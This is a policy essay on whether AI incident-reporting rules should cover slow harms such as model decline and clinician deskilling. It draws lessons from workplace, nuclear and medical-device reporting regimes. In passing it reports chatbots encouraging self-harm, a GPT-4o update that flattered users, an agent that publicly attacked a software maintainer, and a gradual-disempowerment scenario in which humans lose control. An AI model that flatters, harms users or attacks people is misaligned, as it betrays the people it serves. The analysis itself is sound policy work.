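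A dated event also makes a duty easier to enforce. If a provider learned of a break-in on 1 June and had 15 days to report it, an inspector can see on 17 June that the report is late. Clear duties seem to change behaviour. In US states that closed the loophole for encrypted data in their breach-reporting laws, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%, according to a study that Wei and Heim cite. But closing a loophole doesn't require a suddenness test. A duty to report when a model's sensitivity falls below 85% over six months would be just as clear. American courts, by contrast, still disagreed about the meaning of "sudden" after some twenty years of pollution claims.

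People can also count events that happen on a specific date. One study estimated that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reach the US Federal Aviation Administration's reporting systems. That estimate required agreement on what counts as one collision.

However, the number of recorded incidents does not measure the rate at which AI does harm. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) explain that the number also depends on how readily people report incidents and how much they use AI. They studied conversations in which Americans sought support from a chatbot over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and counted a response as harmful if it encouraged these thoughts or failed to discourage them.

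| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 |
| Estimated conversations seeking support | 4 million | 12 million |
| Estimated conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share with a harmful response | 60% | 33% |

According to the estimates, the number of harmful responses rose by about two-thirds, while the chance of getting one fell by almost half. Someone who looked only at the database might think the danger had grown sixfold. The estimates are rough because they apply OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT to every chatbot. Mengesha and colleagues put only a 59% probability on their conclusion that use is growing while harm per conversation falls.

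The need to preserve evidence is a better reason to treat sudden events differently. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) quotes a draft of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which asked companies to report the chain of events behind a serious incident, as far as they could reconstruct it, and its root cause. An investigator who knows the hour of a break-in knows which logs to save. A company would have to keep two years of logs to investigate a two-year decline the same way, and Sidhu and colleagues note that logging users' data raises privacy concerns. This justifies a short deadline for sudden events, but not leaving out slow ones.

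### Who has a reason to measure?

Tax law and insurance can leave the cost of gradual wear to the owner, who has good reason to fix a rotten roof even without a deduction. A model whose performance declines mostly harms patients, who have no say in its upkeep, so they can't rely on the owner's self-interest in the same way.

Tax rules also encourage people to keep evidence, while reporting rules can discourage it. A homeowner who might claim a casualty loss, as Martin Rosenberg did for his termite damage, has a reason to keep inspection records. An AI provider usually wants its harms not to count as reportable incidents. If it has to report only sudden failures, measuring a slow decline costs money and creates records that a patient's lawyer could use. Wei and Heim cite research on cybersecurity suggesting that firms may deliberately keep less documentation when they fear litigation. Gomez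 and colleagues add that developers are usually the only people who can see a hazard before it causes harm, and have the least incentive to report it.

Extending the reporting duty to slow harm would not solve this by itself, and could make it worse, because a company that tested its model every month would have to report what it found, while a competitor that never tested would have nothing to report. The law would have to require testing too. The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to collect data on how they perform in use, but Mengesha and colleagues point out that it doesn't specify how to analyse the data.

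Legal protection for reports might help. In a survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if lawyers couldn't obtain the reports for use in court. But injured patients would then find it harder to prove their cases.

### What Wei and Heim's definition leaves out

Even researchers who favour broad reporting tend to define an incident as an event. Wei and Heim's definition covers near misses, deliberate misuse and harm from a system that is working normally, but it still requires something to happen.

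A chatbot might get slightly worse with each update at recognising users in distress. This weakness is a hazard, which Wei and Heim call a "situation" once the public can use the chatbot. They class hazards and situations as "issues" rather than incidents because neither is an event. If the chatbot then gives a user dangerous advice, that is an incident, whether or not the user is harmed.

The definition therefore covers each of these incidents, but not the rise in their number from one month to the next. That rise isn't an event, and it doesn't fit well as an issue either, because Wei and Heim's issues are conditions that come before harm, and here the harm has already begun. It is also harder to find, because someone has to compare many cases over time, whereas developers can discover a hazard by testing the model, and people often discover an incident because somebody was hurt.

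Wei and Heim don't suggest that regulators should ignore issues. They note that some reporting systems in nuclear power and aviation appear to accept reports of issues as well as incidents. Their main concern is that product complaints could crowd out safety reports. They also say their definition isn't ready for practical use, and they leave open whether other policies would serve learning and accountability better than incident reporting.

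### Ten incidents and eight criteria

Gomez and colleagues tested whether rules for escalating AI incidents identify the cases they should. They wrote eight criteria for when an incident needs an international response, borrowing from public health, finance and other fields. The criteria include whether AI helped cause the harm, whether earlier incidents had the same root cause, how severe the harm was on a five-level scale, and whether it crossed borders. They then applied the criteria in order to ten incidents, considered what evidence would have been available at different times, and changed some of the facts to see when the outcome would change.

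| Outcome | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Escalate | State-sponsored hacking with an AI coding tool; the Grok images; psychological harm from chatbots; Russian influence campaigns; Russian disinformation planted in AI training data |
| Alert other countries | An exposed database on a platform for AI agents; an agent that publicly attacked a software maintainer |
| Discard | An alleged ricin plot; military targeting; OpenAI's alleged failure to warn the authorities about a violent user |

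The criteria worked well for incidents with a clear start and one severe harm, such as the hacking. The psychological-harm case was much harder. It drew on OpenAI's disclosure that about 500,000 people who used ChatGPT in a given week showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Some of them would have shown these signs anyway, so the figure is not a count of people ChatGPT harmed. Each conversation alone fell below the threshold, and nobody could tell whether a particular conversation had caused harm. The case escalated only because one criterion let the assessors group incidents with a common cause and judge their combined severity. Gomez and colleagues find no such provision in California's SB 53, and say the EU AI Act refers to harm spreading "at scale" without explaining how to detect a pattern.

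Even with grouping, the result is not clear-cut. The paper says the combined severity triggered escalation, which required level 4, but also that the case scored no higher than level 3 in any single category when measured against numerical descriptions. The scale had no way to add up moderate harms from different categories, so the outcome seems to have depended on the assessors' judgement.

Grouping also doesn't establish when a regulator should act. Gomez and colleagues use the term "standing conditions" for harms that continue at low severity across a large population, with no clear beginning or end. If half a million users show these signs every week, a rule based on the presence of harm would require the same report every week. Gomez and colleagues would instead have companies report unusual changes in the rate, severity or distribution of harm. Companies would first need to agree on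 categories of harm and collect enough data for a baseline.

The exercise is weaker evidence about the laws themselves. Gomez and colleagues applied their own criteria to the ten incidents and based their criticism of the EU AI Act and SB 53 largely on the laws' wording. Nine of the ten incidents were already in the AI Incident Database, so someone had noticed them. None involved a model losing accuracy or users losing skill, problems that would probably have been harder to notice.

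*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a much larger study, reports the same weakness in its own data, which cover 1,331 incidents involving children, drawn from three public repositories. It says that slow harms, such as growing dependence on a chatbot, "rarely produce a discrete reportable event" and are therefore probably undercounted. The study can't show how many are missing because it had only the recorded incidents.

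### Could the worst harm happen without an event?

Some researchers think that the gravest harm from AI could be slow. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could permanently lose control of their societies without any AI system seizing power. They claim that economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers. If AI does most of the work, a government funded mainly by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens. Competition pushes each company and state to replace people with AI, even if all of them would prefer that nobody did. Losing influence in one area also makes it harder to keep influence in another, for example when companies use their growing wealth to lobby against limits on AI.

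An incident-reporting regime would struggle with gradual loss of control even without a suddenness test. Every AI system could do what its owner asked, so there might be no malfunction to report, and the economy could appear to thrive throughout. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) similarly describes it as a risk that doesn't come from a single agent or defining event.

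Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) describes a slow catastrophe that does end in an event. Smaller harms such as manipulation, surveillance and job losses weaken society until a shock, in her example an AI-driven cyberattack on power grids across three continents, causes a collapse from which it can't recover. The weakened society is like Christina Alphonso's wall, which had become so weak that a modest extra load could bring it down. A suddenness test would cover the cyberattack, but by then a report would be of little use. Many of the smaller harms could themselves be reportable incidents, though, and Kasirzadeh wants monitoring systems that track both individual incidents and their cumulative effects.

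Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both accounts include feedback that makes matters worse but none that counteracts it. Jedlička expects people to interpret what is happening to them and organise against it, and thinks the resulting conflict could reverse the process or make it much more abrupt. Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice and coordinate, but they think pressure from several directions at once would make resistance difficult. History partly supports Jedlička, since people have often changed the course of a technology. But in the past, states and employers depended on human labour, and Kulveit and colleagues describe what might happen once they no longer do.

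### Reports, statistics or research?

Someone could argue that even serious slow harm belongs in statistics and research. Mengesha and colleagues take this view of harms that are too widespread, diffuse or private for individual reports, and recommend surveys and data from AI companies instead. Kulveit and colleagues want figures such as AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions made primarily by AI, and the proportion of popular content that people still create. They also want research into the points beyond which lost influence would be hard to regain. Statistics are clearly the better tool for harm on that scale, because no single company could file a useful incident report about AI's growing share of the economy.

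Statistics can miss changes too. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect a rise and fall within one period. The GPT-4o update that flattered users, for example, lasted only days, so an annual comparison could miss it. Mengesha and colleagues also couldn't classify the trend for cyberattacks or deepfake scams.

Much of the disagreement is only about which channel to use. Gomez and colleagues want companies to report changes in slow harm, Mengesha and colleagues want surveys and company data, and Kulveit and colleagues want new indicators, but all of them want someone to measure it. A hospital with 24 monthly figures showing a decline in its model could put the same figures in an incident report, a regular statistical return or a research paper.

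There are also disagreements about facts, including whether companies will produce good figures without a legal duty. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) cites a 2024 index in which 14 major AI developers scored an average of 15% for transparency about the downstream impact of their models, their worst result in any area. Some have since published more. Gomez and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis of 1.5 million conversations with its model Claude, which found a severe potential for disempowerment in fewer than one in 1,000, though the rate rose between late 2024 and late 2025. But they describe such disclosures as one-off snapshots, and other companies use different categories, so regulators can't easily compare or combine the results.

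It is also unclear whether anyone can track accumulating harm well enough to act on it. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that this may be impossible and replies that the complexity calls for better monitoring. That is a good reason to try, but not evidence that the monitoring would work. The fear of a flood of reports is also largely untested, because none of this work estimates how many useful reports a duty to report slow harm would produce.

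Jedlička expects society to resist in time, but whether it would is also a question of fact, and the answer affects how urgent the figures are. The study of the Veterans Health Administration's risk score appeared years after the outcomes it measured, whereas Article 73 sets deadlines of days. If a hospital had to send its monthly figures to the regulator by a fixed date, and someone there had to read them, it would matter much less whether the law called them incident reports.

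## How do other safety regimes make slow harm reportable?

Regulators of workplaces, nuclear plants and medical devices already collect reports of harm that builds up over years. Some publish a list of slowly developing conditions that employers must report. Others set a limit on how far a measurement may worsen from an earlier one, require a report when a safety barrier is in bad condition, or ask manufacturers to report a rise in minor incidents. A regulator could adapt any of these methods to an AI model whose performance is declining or to doctors who are losing a skill, but somebody would first have to look for the damage.

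### Listing diseases by name

In Great Britain, employers report harm at work under the Reporting of Injuries, Diseases and Dangerous Occurrences Regulations (RIDDOR). The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national workplace regulator, applies something close to a suddenness test to accidents. According to HSE's *RIDDOR explained*, an accident must be separate and identifiable, and gradual exposure such as repetitive lifting doesn't count as one.

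But employers must also report diagnosed cases of certain diseases, which don't need a dated event. The current list has six entries, mostly disorders of the hand and arm, along with dermatitis and asthma. Separate categories cover cancers and other diseases from carcinogens, mutagens and biological agents. Each entry on the list pairs a disease with a kind of work. Carpal tunnel syndrome, for example, is reportable if the job involves regular use of percussive or vibrating tools. Employers must report a case when a doctor identifies, in writing, new symptoms or a significant worsening of old ones. As with the manifestation rule in asbestos insurance, the relevant date is that of the diagnosis, so nobody has to work out when the tools began to damage the wrist.

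This approach fails when a disease is missing from the list. In 2013 the government cut the list from 47 diseases to six, which don't include silicosis, an irreversible lung disease caused by inhaling silica dust. HSE's *Consultation on proposals for The Reporting of Injuries, Diseases and Dangerous Occurrences* (2026) describes reports of rising cases, and of deaths, among workers who make kitchen and bathroom worktops from engineered stone. HSE learns about silicosis mainly from chest specialists and coroners. Specialists report cases voluntarily, but the data are anonymous, so HSE can't find the workplace. Coroners identify individual workers, but only after the worker has died.

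HSE proposes to expand the list to 19 diseases. Nine would return from the old list, among them asbestosis and the group of lung diseases that includes silicosis, and four would be new, including noise-induced hearing loss. HSE expects only about 797 more reports a year, which suggests that listing slow harms doesn't have to produce many. The additional reports would cost employers and regulators roughly £31 each, or £25,000 a year in total.

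One reason for the low estimate may be that employers report so little slow harm in the first place.

| | Reports to regulators in a year | Workers who say it happened to them, per year | Workers per report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-fatal injuries to employees | 59,219 | 623,000 | 11 |
| Ill health | about 1,500 | 679,000 new cases | 450 |

These ratios don't show how often employers break the law, because many injuries are too minor to report and many illnesses, including work-related stress, aren't on the list. But the gap between the two rows is very large. HSE suggests that firms may not report illness because they want to protect their reputation as employers, and that an illness that appears years later is hard to attribute to any one exposure. Over-reporting is also a problem, as about 8% of all RIDDOR reports in 2024/25 didn't meet the criteria. HSE singles out unnecessary reports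 of falls and minor injuries to members of the public, which are sudden harms.

HSE's criteria for adding a disease to such a list are a known link between the diagnosed condition and a specific work activity, clear standards for controlling the risk, and a possible need for the regulator to step in. Lost skill doesn't yet meet the first, because nobody diagnoses it and the colonoscopy studies haven't settled whether using AI causes a lasting loss. HSE left work-related stress off the proposed list partly because it is difficult to define in a way that employers would apply consistently, and lost skill would probably be at least as difficult to define.

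Model decline is better suited to a list. One entry could be a five-point fall in the sensitivity of a cancer-screening tool, and an independent laboratory could determine whether it had occurred. The silicosis cases suggest, however, that a regulator who lists only known kinds of decline will learn about new ones late.

### A measured drop in hearing

American employers have to record hearing loss when a test reveals it, however long the loss took. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Recording criteria for cases involving occupational hearing loss* sets two conditions, which the worker must meet in the same ear:

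- The hearing threshold, averaged over 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 hertz, has risen by at least 10 decibels since the worker's baseline test. (The threshold is the quietest sound the person can hear, so a higher number means worse hearing.)
- The average threshold at those frequencies is now at least 25 decibels above audiometric zero, the reference level for normal hearing.

The loss must also be work-related. This version of the rule took effect in 2003, and FindLaw's January 2025 copy has the same two conditions.

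Suppose a factory worker has these results in one ear, all in decibels.

| Test | 2,000 Hz | 3,000 Hz | 4,000 Hz | Average | Rise since baseline | Recordable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 (baseline) | 5 | 10 | 15 | 10 | – | – |
| 2022 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 20 | 10 | No |
| 2026 | 15 | 25 | 35 | 25 | 15 | Yes |

In 2022 the worker's hearing has declined enough to meet the first condition, but it is still too good to meet the second. By 2026 it meets both. (An employer may adjust for ageing when applying the first condition, but not the second. The table makes no adjustment.) The employer doesn't have to decide in which year the damage happened, and the result would be the same if an explosion had caused the damage instantly.

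The rule depends on a separate noise standard that requires employers to provide hearing tests. ISHN's *All about OSHA's audiogram requirements* explains that employers must make tests available to all employees whose noise exposure averages 85 decibels or more over eight hours. They must obtain the baseline within six months of a worker's first exposure above that level, according to guidance collected by CAOHC, an accreditation body for hearing conservation. Employers can't replace the baseline with each year's result, which would hide a steady decline. However, an audiologist or doctor may substitute a later test if the loss is persistent or the worker's hearing has significantly improved.

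This is the closest existing model for a rule on deskilling. The hospital with the brain-scan tool could give each doctor its test of 100 stored scans before the tool arrived, and an equally difficult test every year afterwards. If the hospital flagged any doctor who missed at least seven more scans than on the first test, it would catch a true rise from 5 misses to 15 about 80% of the time and wrongly flag about 2% of doctors who hadn't changed. A second condition, such as at least 10 misses on the new test, could exclude doctors who had declined a little but were still good.

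Some details of the hearing rule wouldn't carry over. In the Polish colonoscopy study, the whole decline appeared within about three months of the detector's arrival. If skills can fade that fast, six months is too long to wait for a baseline, and the hospital would need to test its doctors before it switched the tool on. Trainees who have always worked with AI have no earlier level to compare with, so only the second condition could apply to them. Stored images and video also can't test some skills, such as how well a colonoscopist steers the instrument to bring a growth into view.

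Retesting a model on stored scans could be misleading. An unaltered model will normally give the same answers to the same 100 scans every year, even while it gets worse on current patients because the scanners or the patients have changed. To detect this, the hospital would need recent cases with confirmed diagnoses. Stored scans are better for checking whether a supplier's update has made the model worse.

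The hearing rule also has employers record the result in their own log of injuries and illnesses. If lost skill were logged the same way, an inspector could ask for the record, but employers would not have to notify the regulator about every doctor who had a bad test.

### A safety barrier in bad condition

American nuclear plants have to report serious damage even if it hasn't hurt anyone. The operator must notify the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) of any "event or condition" that leaves the plant, including its principal safety barriers, seriously degraded. *Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors*, in the government's online copy of federal regulations (eCFR), allows eight hours for this. eCFR's *Licensee event report system* also requires a written report within 60 days of discovery. Neither duty depends on how quickly the damage happened, although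 the eight hours run from the "occurrence", which is an odd starting point for a condition that took years to develop.

The Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had such a condition in 2002. Its reactor sat in a steel vessel with a lid more than six inches thick, and dozens of vertical tubes, called nozzles, passed through the lid. The plant shut down in February so that workers could refuel it and check the nozzles for cracks. On 5 March, a cracked nozzle tipped sideways after a machine had been repairing it, which the thick steel around it should have prevented. NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report* describes the cavity that staff found next to the nozzle, which covered 20 to 30 square inches and went right through the steel.

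Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked through a crack in the nozzle and corroded the lid. Only a thin stainless steel lining, which was not designed to hold back the pressure, still kept the reactor's cooling water in. The lining had bulged slightly and begun to crack. If it had given way and the backup systems had failed, the core would probably have melted. Between 6 and 10 March, the operator told the NRC about the cavity, according to an NRC letter (2002).

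The corrosion had gone unseen for at least four years. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by Congress's auditors, cites a preliminary NRC estimate that the plant could have run another 2 to 13 months before the lid failed.

There had been many signs of the leak in the lid. From 1995 to mid-1998, the cooling system lost no more than about 0.06 gallons of water a minute from unidentified leaks. The rate then rose to as much as 0.8, mostly because of a faulty valve, whose leakage hid the leak in the lid. The operator fixed the valve in 1999, but the rate settled at between 0.15 and 0.25 gallons a minute, up to four times its old level. NRC staff knew about the increase but didn't pursue it aggressively, because the limit was 1 gallon a minute. Boric acid also clogged the building's air coolers. They had seldom needed cleaning before 1998, but workers cleaned them 28 times between late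 1998 and May 2001, and the operator came to treat this as routine maintenance.

The fixed limit failed here because leakage could rise sharply and still stay below it, just as a chatbot's errors can rise sharply while its accuracy stays above a guaranteed minimum of 90%. If the NRC had required an explanation whenever unidentified leakage doubled from its historical level, the rule would have applied from mid-1998, and still applied after the operator fixed the valve. Such a rule might not have been enough at every plant, because laboratory tests had shown that leaks too small to measure could corrode about four inches of steel a year.

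The duty to report a degraded barrier worked as written, but it began only when somebody found the cavity. The operator's staff had not inspected the lid properly, and deposits had covered part of it since at least 1996. *Root Cause Analysis of the Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation* (Wood, McLaughlin and Loehlein, 2002), the operator's own analysis, concluded that inadequate inspection had prevented early detection. The NRC also inspected the plant less because it had rated the company a good performer. In 1993 the industry had predicted that inspections would reveal this kind of corrosion well before it became dangerous, and the NRC had agreed.

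The NRC once considered requiring earlier warnings. The Federal Register's *Reporting Requirements for Nuclear Power Reactors and Independent Spent Fuel Storage Installations* (2000) describes a proposal to require a report when a single component was significantly degraded and the same problem could reasonably be expected to affect similar components in the plant. Commenters objected, and the current rule has no such requirement. The rule does cover a single cause that could disable safety equipment in different systems, but that criterion exempts "normal and expected wear or degradation". The NRC has since clarified its guidance on what counts as "seriously" degraded, after reviewing notices that plants had submitted and then retracted.

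Of the four methods, this one best matches the reason deskilling matters. If a hospital relies on its doctors to catch the tool's mistakes, the doctors are a safety barrier, and the hospital would have to report finding that they missed three times as many bleeds as before, even if no patient had been hurt. The hospital would be the natural reporter because it employs the doctors and would receive the test results. But while engineers at Davis-Besse knew how thick the lid should have been, few hospitals have a written specification of how well their doctors should perform without AI. The regulator would have to set one or require each hospital to set its own.

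The maker's documentation can serve as the specification for a declining model, but this works poorly if the maker promises too little. A regulator who borrowed the nuclear rule might do better to count a model as degraded when its error rate has doubled, even if it still performs above the documented minimum.

### A rise in small incidents

Trend reporting is a duty to report a significant rise in events that need not be reported individually. Article 88 of the EU's Medical Device Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), requires manufacturers to report statistically significant increases in the frequency or severity of non-serious incidents or expected side effects. The duty applies only if the increase could significantly change the balance of benefit and risk and has led, or may lead, to unacceptable risks to health or safety.

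The manufacturer supplies the baseline by stating in its technical documentation how often it expects such incidents over a given period. It also chooses the statistical method and how long a period to examine. The length of that period can determine whether anyone notices a decline. In the screening example, the model at first misses two ill patients a month and gets steadily worse for two years. If, at the end of the second year, the manufacturer compares the latest results with the original rate, it will on average find the following:

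| Period examined | Extra misses | In standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Month 24 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| Months 22–24 | 6.9 | 3.0 |
| Months 13–24 | 22.2 | 4.8 |

A manufacturer that examined one month at a time would see a typical excess of less than two standard deviations throughout, which it could easily put down to chance. If it instead reviewed the previous twelve months together, every month, the excess would reach three standard deviations in month 18. Regulators can assess a trend report themselves and order the manufacturer to act, but if the manufacturer has chosen too short a period, there may be no report to assess.

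Article 88 has another gap for diagnostic models. Some missed diagnoses will cause serious harm, and the manufacturer must report those individually. MDCG's *Questions and Answers on Trend Reporting* (2025), draft guidance from a group of national regulators, confirms that the trend analysis excludes serious incidents. The 78 misses in the screening example could therefore be split between individual reports and the trend analysis, with too few in either to reveal the decline.

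The same draft explains a better rule for laboratory tests on samples such as blood, which a related regulation covers. Manufacturers of these tests must also report any significant increase in erroneous results compared with the test's stated performance, and they don't have to show that the extra errors create an unacceptable risk. That closely matches what happens when a diagnostic model's accuracy declines. But software that reads scans falls under the Medical Device Regulation, which has no equivalent wording.

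Trend reporting is unlikely to reveal deskilling under either regulation. When a doctor misses a growth with the detector switched off, the device hasn't malfunctioned or given a wrong result, so the miss doesn't enter the manufacturer's count. Misses with the detector on might enter it, but they would look like a problem with the device.

Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to carry out post-market monitoring, which means actively and systematically collecting and analysing data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime. The data can come from the organisations that use the system. The provider must follow a written monitoring plan and use the results to check that the system still complies with the Act. But the Act has no counterpart to Article 88, so a provider that discovers a significant rise in errors doesn't have to report it to the authorities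 for that reason alone. The provider of the system that ranks emergency calls could accurately chart the system's decline without having to report it until there was a serious incident.

Gomez and colleagues (2026) propose that AI companies report unusual changes in harm. This would go further, since it is essentially trend reporting that includes serious cases. The regulator would need to set the observation period, or at least require the company to test more than one, to avoid the problem with Article 88.

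### Yearly figures from chatbot companies

California requires a simpler periodic report for companion chatbots, which are designed to meet people's social needs. Under SB 243, signed in October 2025, operators must report annually to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention starting in July 2027. Each report gives how many times the operator referred users to a crisis service in the previous year and describes the operator's procedures for responding to suicidal thoughts. It contains no personal information about users. Nobody has to identify a sudden event or show that the chatbot caused harm.

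The number of referrals is a poor measure of decline, though. Suppose a million conversations a year involve a user in crisis, and a chatbot makes a referral in 90% of them. If an update makes it worse at recognising distress and the rate drops to 80%, the yearly total falls from 900,000 to 800,000, which a reader could easily mistake for good news. If use also grows by a quarter, the total rises to a million, and the operator appears to be helping more people than before. The state would need to know how many users were in crisis and what share of them the chatbot failed to recognise.

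OpenAI voluntarily published some figures of this kind in October 2025, in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*. It estimated that about 0.07% of users active in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, those rates come to about 560,000 and 1.2 million people. OpenAI warned that because such conversations are so rare, small differences in method can change the figures substantially.

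These are rates, so growth in the number of users wouldn't distort them as it would counts. But they describe the users' condition rather than how well the chatbot responded, so OpenAI's test results in the same publication are more useful for detecting decline. On difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, its updated model behaved as intended 91% of the time, up from 77% for the previous version. If the company repeated the same test on every later version, 91% could serve as a baseline, like the factory worker's first hearing test. No law requires the company to repeat the test, and SB 243 doesn't require such scores.

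### Who would test the doctors?

All of these methods need an earlier level to compare with and someone to take a new measurement. The table lists who could do this in a hospital.

| | Declining model | Doctors' lost skill |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds the baseline? | The maker, from its documentation, and the hospital, from its first months of use | The hospital, if it tested the doctors before the tool arrived |
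| Who can test? | The hospital, because it learns the diagnoses | The hospital, with the tool off |
| Possible threshold | A significant rise in errors over 12 months | Seven more misses per 100 stored scans, and at least 10 in total |
| Who reports? | The maker, using the hospital's data | The hospital |

Filling the first column mostly requires the hospital and the maker to share data. The second is much harder to fill, because few employers seem to test their staff without the tool. A factory can test a worker's hearing without stopping the machines, but a hospital that tests its colonoscopists on real patients has to examine those patients without the detector. Suppose doctors find growths in 34% of patients with the detector and 22% without it. Detecting a six-point fall in one doctor's unaided rate would take roughly 800 examinations, and the doctor would miss growths in about 96 more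 patients than with the detector. Most hospitals would rightly refuse to do this.

Testing doctors on stored scans avoids that harm, for skills that can be tested this way. But doctors who know they are being tested may concentrate harder than they would in ordinary work when the tool fails. If the Polish doctors had become less attentive rather than less able, as Budzyń and colleagues suspect, a formal test might find nothing wrong. Inspectors on Air France's flights had a similar problem.

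Hospitals could get closer to ordinary conditions by using interruptions that happen anyway. They could mark examinations done while a detector is off for an update or a network fault, and later compare them with results from before the detector arrived. One doctor would probably never accumulate enough cases, but if the detector were off 1% of the time, 500 hospitals doing 2,000 examinations each a year would together have 10,000 unaided examinations, enough to detect a much smaller fall than six points in doctors as a group. To make that comparison, a regulator would need hospitals to routinely report figures for every outage, including those in which nobody noticed harm.
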